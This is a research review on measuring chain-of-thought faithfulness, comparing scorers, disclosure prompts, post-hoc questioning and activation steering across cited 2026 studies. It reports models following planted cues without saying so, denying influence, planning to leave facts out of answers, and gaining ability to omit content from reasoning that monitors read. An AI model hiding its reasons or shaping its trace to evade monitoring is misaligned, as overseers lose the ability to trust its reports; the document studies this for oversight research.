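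## How the scorer affects the result

The same traces can get very different acknowledgement rates depending on which word-matching rule or judge model scores them.

### Three scorers on the same traces

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compared three scorers on traces from Young's *Lie to Me*. In those traces, twelve open-weight reasoning models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without cues. Young kept the 10,276 cases in which the model switched to the cued option.

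The first scorer searched the traces for 38 word patterns, such as phrases in which a professor suggests something, and found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of them. The second, which Young calls the pipeline, accepted every trace that matched a pattern and sent the rest to three judge models, which decided by majority vote. Its rate was 82.6%, which could not have been lower than the first scorer's because the judges could only add acknowledgements. The third scorer, a single judge model (Claude Sonnet 4), read all the traces and found an acknowledgement in 69.7%.

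| Cue type | What the cue tells the model | Traces | Pipeline | Sonnet | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes the answer is D | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| Consistency | It chose D in an earlier conversation | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| Metadata | Tags around the question list D as the answer | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| Grader | The automatic grader expects D | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |
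| Unethical | Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed D | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |

(Young also gives rates by cue type for the word patterns alone, but these average about 82%, which doesn't fit the overall 74.4%, so the table omits them.)

Cohen's kappa measures how much more often two scorers agree than they would by chance, given how often each one gives a yes; 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

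$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

On sycophancy cues, the pipeline and Sonnet gave the same label to 56.5% of traces. If each had accepted traces at random at its own rate, 97.3% for the pipeline and 53.9% for Sonnet, they would have agreed on 53.7%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is therefore (56.5 − 53.7) / (100 − 53.7), or 0.06. The pipeline accepted 883 of the 885 traces on which the two disagreed.

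Scorers can also produce similar rates while disagreeing on individual traces. On grader cues, the two rates differ by only 2.9 points, but the labels differ on 543 of the 2,829 traces (19%). The pipeline alone accepted 313 of these and Sonnet alone accepted 230, so the differences mostly cancelled out in the overall rates.

The choice of scorer also changed which models looked most faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranked 1st under the pipeline (98.9%) and 7th under Sonnet (68.3%), while OLMo-3.1-32B moved from 9th to 3rd. The correlation between the two orderings was only 0.67 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.90), although *Lie to Me* describes the relative rankings as stable.

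Other researchers have found steadier rankings. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) reports that one of its two judge models was more lenient on every model tested, but the two judges' rankings correlated at 0.846. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans say that rewording their judge's instructions changed the rates but affected all models similarly. The first paper compared two judge models, and the second compared versions of one judge's prompt. Young's pipeline and Sonnet differed more fundamentally, in what they counted as an acknowledgement.

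### Mention and dependence

Young's word patterns check whether the trace mentions the cue, while Sonnet was prompted to judge whether the answer depended on it. According to *Lie to Me*, the three judges in the pipeline had the same prompt as Sonnet but received only traces that matched no pattern. The pipeline therefore mixes the two criteria, and a trace that matches a pattern passes whatever reasons it gives for the answer.

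The frying-pan question shows how the criteria can give different results for the same trace. Suppose the model, after reading that an engineering professor favours D, writes: "The professor favours D. Working it through for myself, the handle has to carry a full pan for years, and wood chars and works loose. Steel is the strongest, so D." A word-matching rule would count this as an acknowledgement because it mentions the professor. A judge checking whether the trace presents the answer as depending on the professor's opinion would probably reject it, because it gives the strength of steel as the reason and mentions the professor only in passing.

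The tester knows that the model chose wood when the professor's remark was absent, but neither scorer can see this in the trace. The model's claim to have worked it through independently is therefore misleading, and the dependence criterion correctly fails it as an account of the model's reasons.

A judge that scores dependence can only assess what the model wrote about it. If the model had written that it chose steel because the professor did, the trace would pass even if the model had switched for another reason. Chua and Evans found that randomness or sensitivity to small changes in the prompt led models to change their answers about 1% to 5% of the time.

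Researchers also differ on what counts as disclosing an influence. Zaman and Srivastava told their judge to reject traces that deny the influence, such as one saying that the professor's opinion played no part in the decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) examined unstated influences on models' decisions about job, loan and university applications. Its definition of disclosure includes explicitly dismissing a factor, but not merely repeating it.

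Asking about dependence does not always make a scorer stricter. Sonnet accepted more metadata traces than the pipeline did. In one of Young's examples, the model writes that an answer fits the "expected format". This matches none of the patterns, but Sonnet classified it as an indirect reference to the tags. That classification is debatable, since the phrase could also refer to the layout of a multiple-choice question.

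The scoring criterion also affects discrimination. If the model writes "The professor says D, but wood conducts heat poorly, so B", a word-matching rule counts this as acknowledging the cue, even though the model did not follow it. This raises the acknowledgement rate in the unfollowed-cue control and lowers the discrimination score, although the trace may be accurate. A scorer that correctly judged dependence on the cue would not count this sentence as an acknowledgement.

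### Reasoning trace or final answer

Reasoning models produce two texts, a trace and a final answer for the user, and a scorer can read either. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both texts for words related to the cue in 10,506 cases from the same experiment. The words appeared only in the trace in 55.4% of cases, only in the answer in 0.5%, in both in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%.

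GPT-OSS-120B had cue words in 93.0% of its traces and 0.0% of its final answers. The same scorer would rate the model as very open or completely closed, depending on whether it was applied to the traces or the answers. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 95.5% for traces and 72.5% for answers.

Young interprets the gap as models leaving out of their answers what they acknowledge in their reasoning. Some direct evidence supports this, such as a GPT-OSS-120B trace containing a plan not to state that an option is false. But many of GPT-OSS-120B's final answers were just a letter, which leaves no room to acknowledge anything. Instructing the model to explain each answer in a paragraph might raise the 0% considerably without changing the trace.

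The word lists may also make the traces look more open than they are. Young calls the lists conservative because they miss paraphrases, but they include "consistent" for consistency cues, "source" for metadata cues and "evaluation" for grader cues. A trace of several thousand words could easily contain one of these by chance. By this measure, sycophancy was the most openly acknowledged cue type, with cue words missing from both texts in only 2.4% of cases, but with Sonnet as the scorer it had the second-lowest rate of the five cue types in the table. Young accepts that this reversal may come from the scorers rather than the models.

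### Checking judges against human readers

Young had no human labels, so the comparison cannot show which scorer was most often right. *Lie to Me* uses agreement between the pipeline and Sonnet as an internal check, which is weaker evidence than human labels because two models can make the same mistakes. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.822 between two model readers, but cautions that this is not agreement with people. Separately, its automatic detector matched a human label on 80 of 97 examples.

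Arcuschin and colleagues carried out one of the more detailed checks. Two of them labelled 100 model responses for whether each one cited a given factor as a reason for the decision. The kappa between the two labellers was 0.737. Eight judge models had kappas between 0.66 and 0.79 against the human consensus, so the best judges agreed with the humans about as well as the humans agreed with each other. The judges made errors on 4% to 10% of the 79 responses that the humans found clear, and on 24% to 48% of the other 21. The main difficulty was again telling a passing mention from a reason.

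*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a larger check, in which three people labelled 500 explanations that models gave after researchers inserted a hint into the models' reasoning. The judge matched the majority label 93.6% of the time, and most disagreements involved weak or indirect references to the hint.

High agreement with human annotators can be weak evidence of a scorer's accuracy when nearly all the labels are the same. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026), human annotators accepted 122 of 130 text readouts from a coding model as faithful. GPT-5 agreed with them on 93.8% of the readouts, but kappa was only 0.18 because GPT-5 identified just one of the eight readouts that the humans had not accepted.

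Zaman and Srivastava's check has the same problem in reverse, since most of their traces did not acknowledge the cue. They labelled 100 traces by hand and compared two judges. Their reported percentages work out to these counts:

| | Human labels | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces labelled as acknowledging the cue | 16 | 14 | 5 |
| Of these, correct according to the human labels | – | 5 | 4 |
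| Overall accuracy | – | 80% | 87% |

Zaman and Srivastava used gpt-oss-20b as the scorer in their main experiments to save money, but it was less accurate than a scorer that rejected every trace, which would have been right 84% of the time. They were mainly interested in traces that did not acknowledge the cue, so they repeated their other tests using only traces with no cue words and got much the same results.

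The gpt-4o judge was stricter and made fewer errors, but it missed 12 of the 16 acknowledgements and would have put the rate at 5%. The other judge's 14% was closer to the true 16%, although it was wrong about most of the traces it accepted. A judge can also become stricter without becoming more accurate. On a different task, classifying answers, *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that a longer, more detailed prompt cut judges' leniency rate from 81.3% to 52.4% but left accuracy about the same. So the fact that Sonnet's 69.7% is the lowest of Young's three rates doesn't make it the most trustworthy.

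### Scoring before and after a fix

Scorer differences this large could easily be mistaken for the effect of an intervention. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% under Sonnet and 94.8% under the pipeline. A researcher who used the first figure as a baseline and then scored a modified R1 with the pipeline could report a 20-point gain even if the modification had no effect.

Using one scorer throughout avoids this error, but the fix can still change how well the scorer works. Let $a$ be the true share of traces that acknowledge the cue, $s$ the share of those that the scorer catches, and $f$ the share of the other traces that it wrongly accepts. The measured rate is

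$$r = s\,a + f\,(1 - a)$$

If $s$ and $f$ stay the same, a change in $r$ reflects a change in $a$. But many interventions change the wording of the trace, which can change both $s$ and $f$. Suppose half of a model's traces acknowledge the cue, often in roundabout language, and a word-matching rule catches 60% of these with no false alarms. The measured rate is 30%. The model is then prompted to name the source of any opinion in the question. Half of the traces still acknowledge the cue, but the new wording lets the rule catch 90% of them, so the measured rate rises to 45%.

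The prompt might also add mentions that have nothing to do with the model's reasons. Suppose the model follows the cue in 100 traces. Without the prompt, 40 of them mention the professor and 25 give the professor's opinion as a reason. With the prompt, 80 mention the professor and the same 25 give the opinion as a reason. A mention-based score doubles while a dependence-based score stays at 25%. Someone who used only the mention-based score would report a large gain in faithfulness. The prompting experiment carries this risk because it used word matching to score its traces.

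Traces from before and after a fix therefore need at least two scorers, one for mention and one for dependence. This need not cost much, as Young paid $48.99 for Sonnet to judge all 10,276 traces. If only the mention score rises, the fix has probably changed what the model mentions more than how it explains its choices. If both rise, the evidence that the reasoning is more faithful is stronger, but a prompt that asks the model to name the cause of its answer could raise both just by changing the wording. Human readers should also label a sample of traces from each condition without knowing the condition, because a judge that is accurate on a model's usual traces may be less accurate on traces that a fix has reworded.

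## Prompting models to disclose what influenced them

The simplest way to raise an acknowledgement rate is to ask the model for acknowledgements. A developer adds a sentence or two to the prompt telling the model to report any suggestion it finds in the question, without changing the model itself. This instruction may make the model attend to a suggestion it would otherwise have passed over. It may add a sentence to the trace without changing the rest. It may also introduce words that the scorer checks for, since models often repeat the wording of their instructions.

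With such an instruction, the model in the frying-pan example might write that it will ignore the professor's suggestion, then repeat its argument about steel and answer D as before. The added sentence would be false, and the argument would be no better. Zaman and Srivastava give real examples of arguments distorted by a cue that the trace never mentions. In one, the model reinterpreted an "electrical path" as a physical path that must stay unobstructed. An instruction could get the model to mention the cue without fixing reasoning like this.

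### Mehta's experiment

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) reports the most detailed test of such instructions, with 9,154 trials run on 11 models in December 2025. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, and every cue pointed to a wrong answer. In the main experiment, the cue was either a tag marking an answer as verified or a remark that a user who is usually correct believes a certain answer. All the prompts told the model to think step by step, and two added to that instruction.

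| Condition | What the prompt added | Trials | Acknowledged the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 1,908 | 20.7% |
| Monitoring | A note that researchers are monitoring and logging the reasoning, and a request that it be accurate | 1,911 | 21.8% |
| Explicit instruction | An order to check for hints, suggested answers, metadata tags or external information, describe them, and state whether to follow or ignore them | 1,969 | 100% |

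These rates cover every trial with a cue, whether or not the model followed it, so they are not comparable with Anthropic's 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's figure covers only trials where the cue influenced the answer.

Telling models about the monitoring made no significant difference overall (p = 0.38). Acknowledgement rose for four models and fell for seven. Mehta then tried stronger wording, with 220 trials for each version. The most successful version mentioned a review by a safety researcher and higher ratings for transparency, and warned that hidden influences would be flagged. Its acknowledgement rate was 39.5%, against 33.2% for the plain note. The difference is only 14 responses out of 220, and a rough 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 15. Mehta recommends such warnings as a middle ground that avoids the false reports caused by the explicit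 instruction, but never tested them on questions without a cue, so their effect on false reports is unknown.

The explicit instruction had a much larger effect, though its size varied. In the first experiment, it raised acknowledgement from 20.7% to 100%, a gain of 79 points. Mehta cautions that the 100% may not generalise, and in a follow-up with seven types of cue, acknowledgement with the instruction was between 85% and 90%. The baseline varied even more. In another follow-up, the same baseline prompt produced 51.4% acknowledgement, and the instruction raised this to 86.4%, a gain of 35 points.

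A likely reason is that the follow-ups used only some of the models. Baseline rates in the main experiment ranged from 2.0% for GPT-5.2 to 57.1% for Qwen3-235B. Qwen3-235B completed only 57 trials across the three conditions, while most models completed between 550 and 600. Changing which models are included can move the average more than any of the monitoring messages did.

### Questions without a cue

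As an absent-cue control, Mehta also gave the explicit instruction with 220 questions that contained no cue. Mehta describes this as the first measurement of false positives under this kind of prompt. The scorer marked 150 of the responses (68.2%) as acknowledging a cue.

Some of these reports were plainly false. When asked to name the largest mammal on Earth, Claude Opus 4 reported "several potential hints", including that the blue whale stood out as the expected answer. The model had to look for hints, and it treated the ordinary features of an easy question as if someone had planted them.

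Under the instruction, discrimination (the acknowledgement rate with a cue minus the rate without one) was modest. It was 31.8 points (100 − 68.2) using the cued rate from the main experiment and 18.2 points (86.4 − 68.2) using the cued rate from the second follow-up.

Mehta did not run the baseline prompt on questions without a cue, so it is unknown whether this is better or worse than without the instruction. The published figures only limit the missing false-alarm rate to between zero and, probably, the baseline acknowledgement rate, since a response can match the word list by accident whether or not the question contains a cue.

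| | Main experiment | Second follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement at baseline | 20.7% | 51.4% |
| Discrimination at baseline | 0 to 20.7 points | 0 to 51.4 points |
| Discrimination under the instruction | 31.8 points | 18.2 points |
| Change in discrimination | A rise of 11 to 32 points | Anything from a fall of 33 to a rise of 18 |

If the main experiment is more reliable, the instruction improved discrimination. By the second follow-up's figures, the instruction improved discrimination only if at least a third of baseline responses to questions without a cue would have counted as acknowledging one. Both columns also use the 68.2% from a separate experiment on a subset of the models. A few hundred more trials with the baseline prompt would have provided the missing data.

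OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* avoids this problem by building the control into the score. It rates how well a monitor can read a trace by multiplying the monitor's true positive rate by its true negative rate, a metric called g-mean2. If the metric were applied to cue reports, a model that reports a cue every time would score zero, because its true negative rate is zero. Mehta's instructed models would score 1.00 × 0.318, or about 0.32. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, have released code for computing g-mean2 and most of the datasets behind it.

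### Cues that the model ignored

The instruction does worse on the unfollowed-cue control. In the main experiment, instructed models acknowledged every cue, whether or not they followed it. Discrimination on this control is therefore exactly zero, meaning that an acknowledgement gives a reader no information about whether the model followed the cue. Instructed models acknowledged a cue but ignored it in at least 520 trials. Across the three conditions, models acknowledged the cue and still answered correctly in 1,331 trials, and the baseline and monitoring conditions produced only 811 acknowledgements of any kind.

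This is partly because of the scoring. Mehta instructed models to state whether they would follow or ignore whatever they found, which is the information a reader needs, but the scorer only checked whether they mentioned the cue. In one of Mehta's examples, DeepSeek-R1 was asked for the capital of Australia, with a tag confirming Sydney. It wrote that the capital is Canberra, raised the possibility that official sources had changed, and chose Sydney because of the tag. Judging from the text alone, this appears to be an accurate account of a bad decision. It would get the same score as a trace in the frying-pan example that said the model would ignore the professor and then answered D.

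A better metric would compare the stated decision with the answer. Under the same instruction, a model that wrote "I will ignore the tag" would fail if it then chose the tagged option and pass if it ignored the tag as promised. This would still test self-consistency, since a model might sincerely plan to ignore a suggestion and be swayed anyway. Mehta has published the data for every trial, so other researchers could compute this metric without rerunning the experiment.

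### More disclosure and more wrong answers

The second follow-up recorded side effects as well as disclosure. It had 220 trials in each condition.

| | Baseline | Monitoring | Explicit instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the cue | 51.4% | 45.9% | 86.4% |
| Answered correctly | 43.6% | 44.1% | 27.7% |
| Chose the cued wrong answer | 29.5% | 35.0% | 53.2% |
| Hidden cases | 11 | 13 | 1 |

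A hidden case here is one where the model followed the cue without mentioning it and reported noticing it only when Mehta asked afterwards. At baseline, the models chose the cued answer 65 times, and 11 of those cases were hidden (17%). Under the instruction, they chose it 117 times, and one case was hidden (under 1%). Hidden cases almost disappeared under the instruction, but the models also became much easier to mislead.

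The real increase in cue use may be larger than these counts suggest. Mehta infers cue use when a model chooses the cued option, but models sometimes choose a wrong option for other reasons. At baseline, models chose the two other wrong options 59 times, or about 30 times each. If they would have chosen the cued option about as often without a cue, only about 35 of the 65 choices were due to the cue. The same calculation for the instructed models gives about 96 of the 117.

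Mehta's explanation is that the instruction makes the cue more salient, so it weighs more in the decision. The wording may also have contributed, because the instruction opens with "IMPORTANT" and presents following the cue as one of two acceptable choices. This could make a tag marked as verified look more authoritative than it would alone. Mehta did not try an instruction to report suggested answers but never rely on them, which might have affected accuracy differently.

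This complicates any claim that the traces became more faithful. DeepSeek-R1's trace about Sydney may accurately describe how the model reached its answer under the instruction, but the instruction may also have helped cause the decision it describes. Without the instruction, the model might have answered Canberra and never mentioned the tag. A developer who wants to know how a model reasons in ordinary use learns little from a prompt that changes the reasoning, even if the resulting traces are accurate. The developer could keep the instruction for all users, so that the traces describe the model in use, but would then have to accept the extra wrong answers.

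The sizes of these effects are uncertain. Accuracy fell by 15.9 points and cued answers rose by 23.7 points, and both changes are too large to attribute to chance if the questions in each condition were comparable. But Mehta did not use the same questions across conditions and did not systematically record how they were sampled. Harder questions in the instructed condition could have lowered accuracy and made the models more likely to give the cued answer.

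In the main experiment, models followed the cue without acknowledging it 382 times. Mehta classifies 65 of these cases as hidden and the other 317 as ones in which the model denied the cue when asked. But according to Mehta's other figures, models denied noticing a cue only about 33 times in the baseline and monitoring conditions together, and the instructed condition had no unacknowledged cues. Perhaps Mehta also counted a model as denying the cue when it admitted noticing the cue but denied being influenced by it. If Mehta classified the second follow-up in the same way, its counts of 11 and 1 hidden cases leave out most of the times models silently followed the cue. Even so, hidden cue use probably fell, because only 30 of the 220 instructed responses lacked an acknowledgement, compared with 107 at baseline.

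### What the word list counts

Mehta's scorer accepted any response containing a term from a list or part of the cue's own text. The list includes "hint", "tag", "metadata", "suggested", "notice", "observe" and "note that", so a response that says "I notice no hints in this question" matches twice. A response that opens by repeating the task also matches. Two of Mehta's sample responses begin by announcing a check for hints and metadata "as instructed", before they report anything.

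The 68.2% therefore includes both invented cues and correct statements that there was nothing to report. Mehta did not check the scorer against human labels, so the proportions are unknown, though someone could find them by reading the 220 responses. If half of the 150 responses had correctly said that the question contained no hints, the rate of false reports would be 34%, and discrimination in the main experiment would be 66 points instead of 32. If nearly all were like the blue whale response, discrimination would remain at about 32 points.

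The same weakness affects the rates with a cue present. A model that announced a check for hints and then overlooked the tag would still count as acknowledging it. At baseline, where the prompt contained none of the listed words, accidental matches would come mostly from ordinary phrases such as "note that". Such matches can't have been common for GPT-5.2, whose baseline rate was 2.0%. So the instruction probably changed both how often models disclosed cues and how often the scorer made mistakes, and the 79-point gain includes both effects.

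The disclosure rates also depend on which text was scored. Mehta matched words in the models' responses. Developers of closed models do not give outsiders access to the private reasoning, which is why *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* covered only open models. For GPT-5.2 and the other closed models in Mehta's experiment, the rates probably describe an explanation written for the user, which can differ greatly from the trace, as Young found with GPT-OSS-120B. Some of Mehta's low baseline rates might come from models that had discussed the cue privately but left it out of the response. The instruction would then have made the response more open without necessarily changing the trace.

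### Asking afterwards

A developer can also ask a model what influenced its answer after it has responded. After each trial in the main experiment, Mehta asked whether the model had noticed any hints, suggested answers or metadata, and whether they had influenced its reasoning. In the baseline condition, models confirmed noticing the cue in 1,896 of 1,908 trials (99.4%), although they had mentioned it before being asked in only 20.7%. Mehta concludes that the models saw the cues and chose not to report them.

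That conclusion is too strong. The follow-up question names the kinds of thing to look for, and a model can answer it by rereading the original question. A model that confirms the cue can therefore find it when asked, but may not have registered it while working out the answer. Mehta lists this as a limitation, but reports no results from a control that puts the same follow-up question to models that had seen no cue.

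In one exchange, GPT-5.2 was told that a user who is usually correct believes the Red Planet is Jupiter. It answered Jupiter and cited the planet's Great Red Spot as the reason. When Mehta asked about hints, the model wrote that the remark "may have influenced my reasoning more than I initially realized". This could be an accurate report, or it could be the explanation that anyone would give after seeing the wrong answer, the remark and Mehta's question.

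A less leading question drew far fewer admissions in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*. The researchers asked three open models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, and picked an item from each list that the model almost always included, such as Einstein. They then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning that told it to leave the item out and gave either an extreme reason (hatred of humans) or a plausible one (pseudoscientific groups and political propaganda had co-opted Einstein's name). The insertion reduced the item's appearance from over 99% of lists to between 7% and 44%. The researchers then asked the model why it had not mentioned Einstein, and a judge model checked whether the reply gave the inserted reason as the model's own.

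| Model | Disclosed an extreme reason | Disclosed a plausible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |

Models often gave unrelated reasons instead, such as wanting a diversity of fields. The true rates may be somewhat higher than those in the table. The paper says in one place that the follow-up question was asked only about lists that had changed, and in another that it was asked about all 30,000 samples. If it was asked about all of them, some models had to explain why an item was missing when it was on their list. Correcting for this would raise DeepSeek-R1's rate to at most 63% for plausible reasons and about 7% for extreme ones, assuming that every disclosure came from a changed list.

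These results do not directly contradict Mehta's 99.4%. Mehta's figure counts models that confirmed noticing something in the question, while the later study required them to name a cause unprompted. The later study also placed the hint in the model's own reasoning. When the researchers put the same hint in the user's prompt in a small case study, the model attributed the omission to the user's request. Models may more readily report an outside suggestion than a bad reason in their own reasoning. If so, a prompt that gets them to disclose outside suggestions could fail on the influences that matter most to a developer.

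Mehta's instruction has a similar limitation. It told models to look for suggested answers and metadata tags, the same cues used in the main experiment. The follow-up with seven types of cue shows that the effect extends to appeals to textbooks, experts and majorities, but each of these also planted an answer in the question.

### Whether models can shape their reasoning on request

A prompt can raise the score only if models can change their text as instructed. In early 2026, models had little ability to do this in their reasoning traces. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced over 13,000 tasks, each combining a benchmark problem with an instruction about the reasoning. The instructions included writing only in lowercase, avoiding certain keywords, and adding a given word to every sentence. Frontier models complied in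 between 0.1% and 15.4% of traces. They often continued to violate the instruction after noting in the trace that they were doing so.

OpenAI welcomed this result because a model that can't control its reasoning text can't easily hide misbehaviour from a monitor. The result also matters for disclosure prompts, because a requested disclosure is weak evidence about the model's process if the model can add or remove text on request without changing how it solves the problem. A large change in the trace is less likely to be cosmetic when the model has little such control.

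The OpenAI figures do not resolve the doubts about Mehta's result, though. Adding one sentence about a tag is much easier than avoiding a keyword throughout a long solution. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, which presents the same set of tasks, also reports in its abstract that models control their visible answers better than their reasoning. It reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied only 5% of the time with instructions such as reasoning about a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". The same model acknowledged 100% of cues under Mehta's instruction, which is less surprising if Mehta's scorer was reading text written for the user.

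OpenAI also used an automated search to find prompts that increased control. The prompts worked on the types of instruction used in the search, but the gains transferred poorly to new types, such as instructions to leave out the spaces between words. A search for a good disclosure prompt would probably have the same problem, so a high score on the cues used in the search is weak evidence of how well the prompt works on other cues.

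Models seem to be gaining control over their reasoning text. In March, OpenAI found that this control fell by more than a factor of ten as one small open model, OLMo-3-7B, was trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning. In November, another OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), reported that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase it. The effect of reinforcement learning therefore probably depends on how the training is done.

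The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, found a similar trend in its tests of unreleased models. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on these tests, adds that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only when models were explicitly instructed to do it, and gives no figures for how often it happens in ordinary use.

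A disclosure prompt may therefore raise scores more on newer models just because they follow instructions about their reasoning more closely. Researchers could estimate this effect by giving the same models a placebo instruction to mention something irrelevant, such as the length of the question or the first option on the list. If compliance with the placebo rose from one model to the next by as much as disclosure did, better instruction following would be enough to explain the improvement in disclosure.

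## Steering activations towards disclosure

Activation steering changes a model's internal activations while it writes its reasoning trace, without changing the question. Unlike a prompt that asks for disclosure, steering gives the model no instruction to follow or words to repeat. If the steered model acknowledges cues more often, it isn't because it was told to, but it may be mentioning them more without describing its reasoning more faithfully.

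### Building and adding a steering vector

At each layer of the network, a model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is a list of the same length that researchers add to the activations at one layer. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, made their main vectors in four steps:

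1. They gave a model questions with a cue, and a judge model sorted the traces into those that acknowledged the cue and those that did not.
2. At one layer, they averaged the activations over the tokens of each response, and then over each group of traces.
3. They subtracted the average for the non-acknowledging traces from the average for the acknowledging ones.
4. While the model answered new questions, they added a scaled copy of this difference at every token it generated.

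In symbols, with $h_t$ for the activations at generated token $t$ and $\alpha$ for the strength of the steering,

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{ack}} - \bar{h}_{\text{non}} \qquad\qquad h_t' = h_t + \alpha\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

If each activation had only two numbers and the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), the difference would be (2, 0). Scaling that to length 1 and multiplying by a strength of 5 would give (5, 0), which the intervention would add to the activation at every token.

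The vector contains everything that differs on average between the two groups, including differences unrelated to faithfulness. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, found a similar problem with probes, which are simple classifiers that read activations. They had DeepSeek-14B reread its own analyses of possibly vulnerable code, and trained probes to detect whether an analysis contained a given step. The probes achieved AUCs of 0.84 to 0.98, where 0.5 is chance, but classifiers that saw only the words did about as well. The probes' advantage over those classifiers was also no greater on the model's own analyses than on another model's. The probes may therefore have detected only what the text was about. Likewise, a vector built from traces that mention a professor may represent text about professors more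 than openness about reasons.

In an early attempt at steering, *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) used probes to find the attention heads of Llama-3-8B whose activations best predicted a faithfulness score, then shifted the activations of two, four or eight of those heads in the direction of higher scores. Faithfulness scores rose only marginally, and accuracy fell. The best heads and steering strengths also varied between datasets.

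### Recoveries and regressions

Occhipinti, Abate and Schoots (2026), in *Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models*, reported much larger effects in reasoning models. Steering achieved recovery rates of up to 46%, with collateral effects below 5%. Vectors built from text the model had not written worked about as well as those built from its own traces.

According to Nguyen and colleagues, this recovery rate counts only traces that were unfaithful at baseline, and the collateral effects are the traces that got worse. Nguyen and colleagues instead report the net change over all traces. Let $b$ be the share of traces that are faithful at baseline, $R$ the share of unfaithful traces that become faithful, and $C$ the share of faithful traces that stop being so. The net change is

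$$\Delta = (1-b)\,R - b\,C$$

With a recovery rate of 46% and a regression rate of 5%, the net gain is about 21 points if half the traces were faithful at baseline, but almost nothing if 90% were.

A recovery rate can be high even if steering only shuffles which traces mention the cue. Suppose 55% of traces acknowledge the cue, and steering makes the model rewrite each trace from scratch with the same 55% chance of acknowledging it. Steering would then "recover" 55% of the unfaithful traces, but 45% of the faithful ones would regress and the overall rate would stay the same. The low collateral effects that Occhipinti and colleagues report are therefore as important as the 46%, since shuffling would have produced many more regressions.

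Real results can have similar recovery rates but very different net gains, or the reverse. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) concerns faithfulness to a task rather than the faithfulness of a reasoning trace, but it reports recoveries and regressions in full for 30 cases in which researchers removed one direction from a model's activations. The other two rows are Nguyen and colleagues' results for Gemma-3 12B with a professor cue, converted to the same form.

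| Experiment | Faithful at baseline | Recovered | Regressed | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Emergent Unfaithfulness* | 18 of 30 | 11 of 12 (92%) | 1 of 18 (6%) | +33 points |
| Nguyen and colleagues, MMLU | 62% | about 76% | about 5% | +26 points |
| Nguyen and colleagues, GPQA | 55% | about 49% | about 29% | +6 points |

The GPQA recovery rate is slightly higher than Occhipinti and colleagues' best figure, yet the acknowledgement rate barely rose.

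### Where steering raised acknowledgement

Nguyen and colleagues tested Gemma-3 4B, Qwen-3.5 9B and Gemma-3 12B on multiple-choice questions from three datasets: MMLU, GPQA (graduate-level science) and BBH (varied reasoning tasks). Each question came with one cue pointing to a wrong answer. For GPQA, the cue was a Stanford professor's opinion, metadata containing an answer, a piece of grading code, or a message about unauthorised access. For MMLU and BBH, it was always the professor's opinion. Each test had between 129 and 165 questions, including those where the model did not follow the cue.

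The table gives the percentage-point change in the acknowledgement rate when the vector came from the same dataset and cue as the test.

| Dataset and cue | Gemma-3 4B | Qwen-3.5 9B | Gemma-3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, professor | near 0 | near 0 | +26 |
| BBH, professor | near 0 | near 0 | +10 |
| GPQA, professor | +2 | +5 | +6 |
| GPQA, metadata | −7 | −2 | +4 |
| GPQA, grading code | +2 | +6 | +1 |
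| GPQA, unauthorised access | −1 | −4 | +18 |

Only Gemma-3 12B gained reliably. Its pooled gain on GPQA was 7 points, more than half of which came from the unauthorised-access cue. For the professor cue on GPQA, the 90% confidence interval ran from a 3-point fall to a 15-point rise.

The method used to build the vector made little difference. Besides the vectors from real traces, the researchers made synthetic ones from templated text that either acknowledged or ignored the cue. They made two other types by optimisation, adjusting a vector until the model was likely to write a target text. One target was an acknowledgement of the specific cue, and the other was only a resolution to consider the hints in the problem. On MMLU, all four methods raised Gemma-3 12B's acknowledgement by 24 to 28 points.

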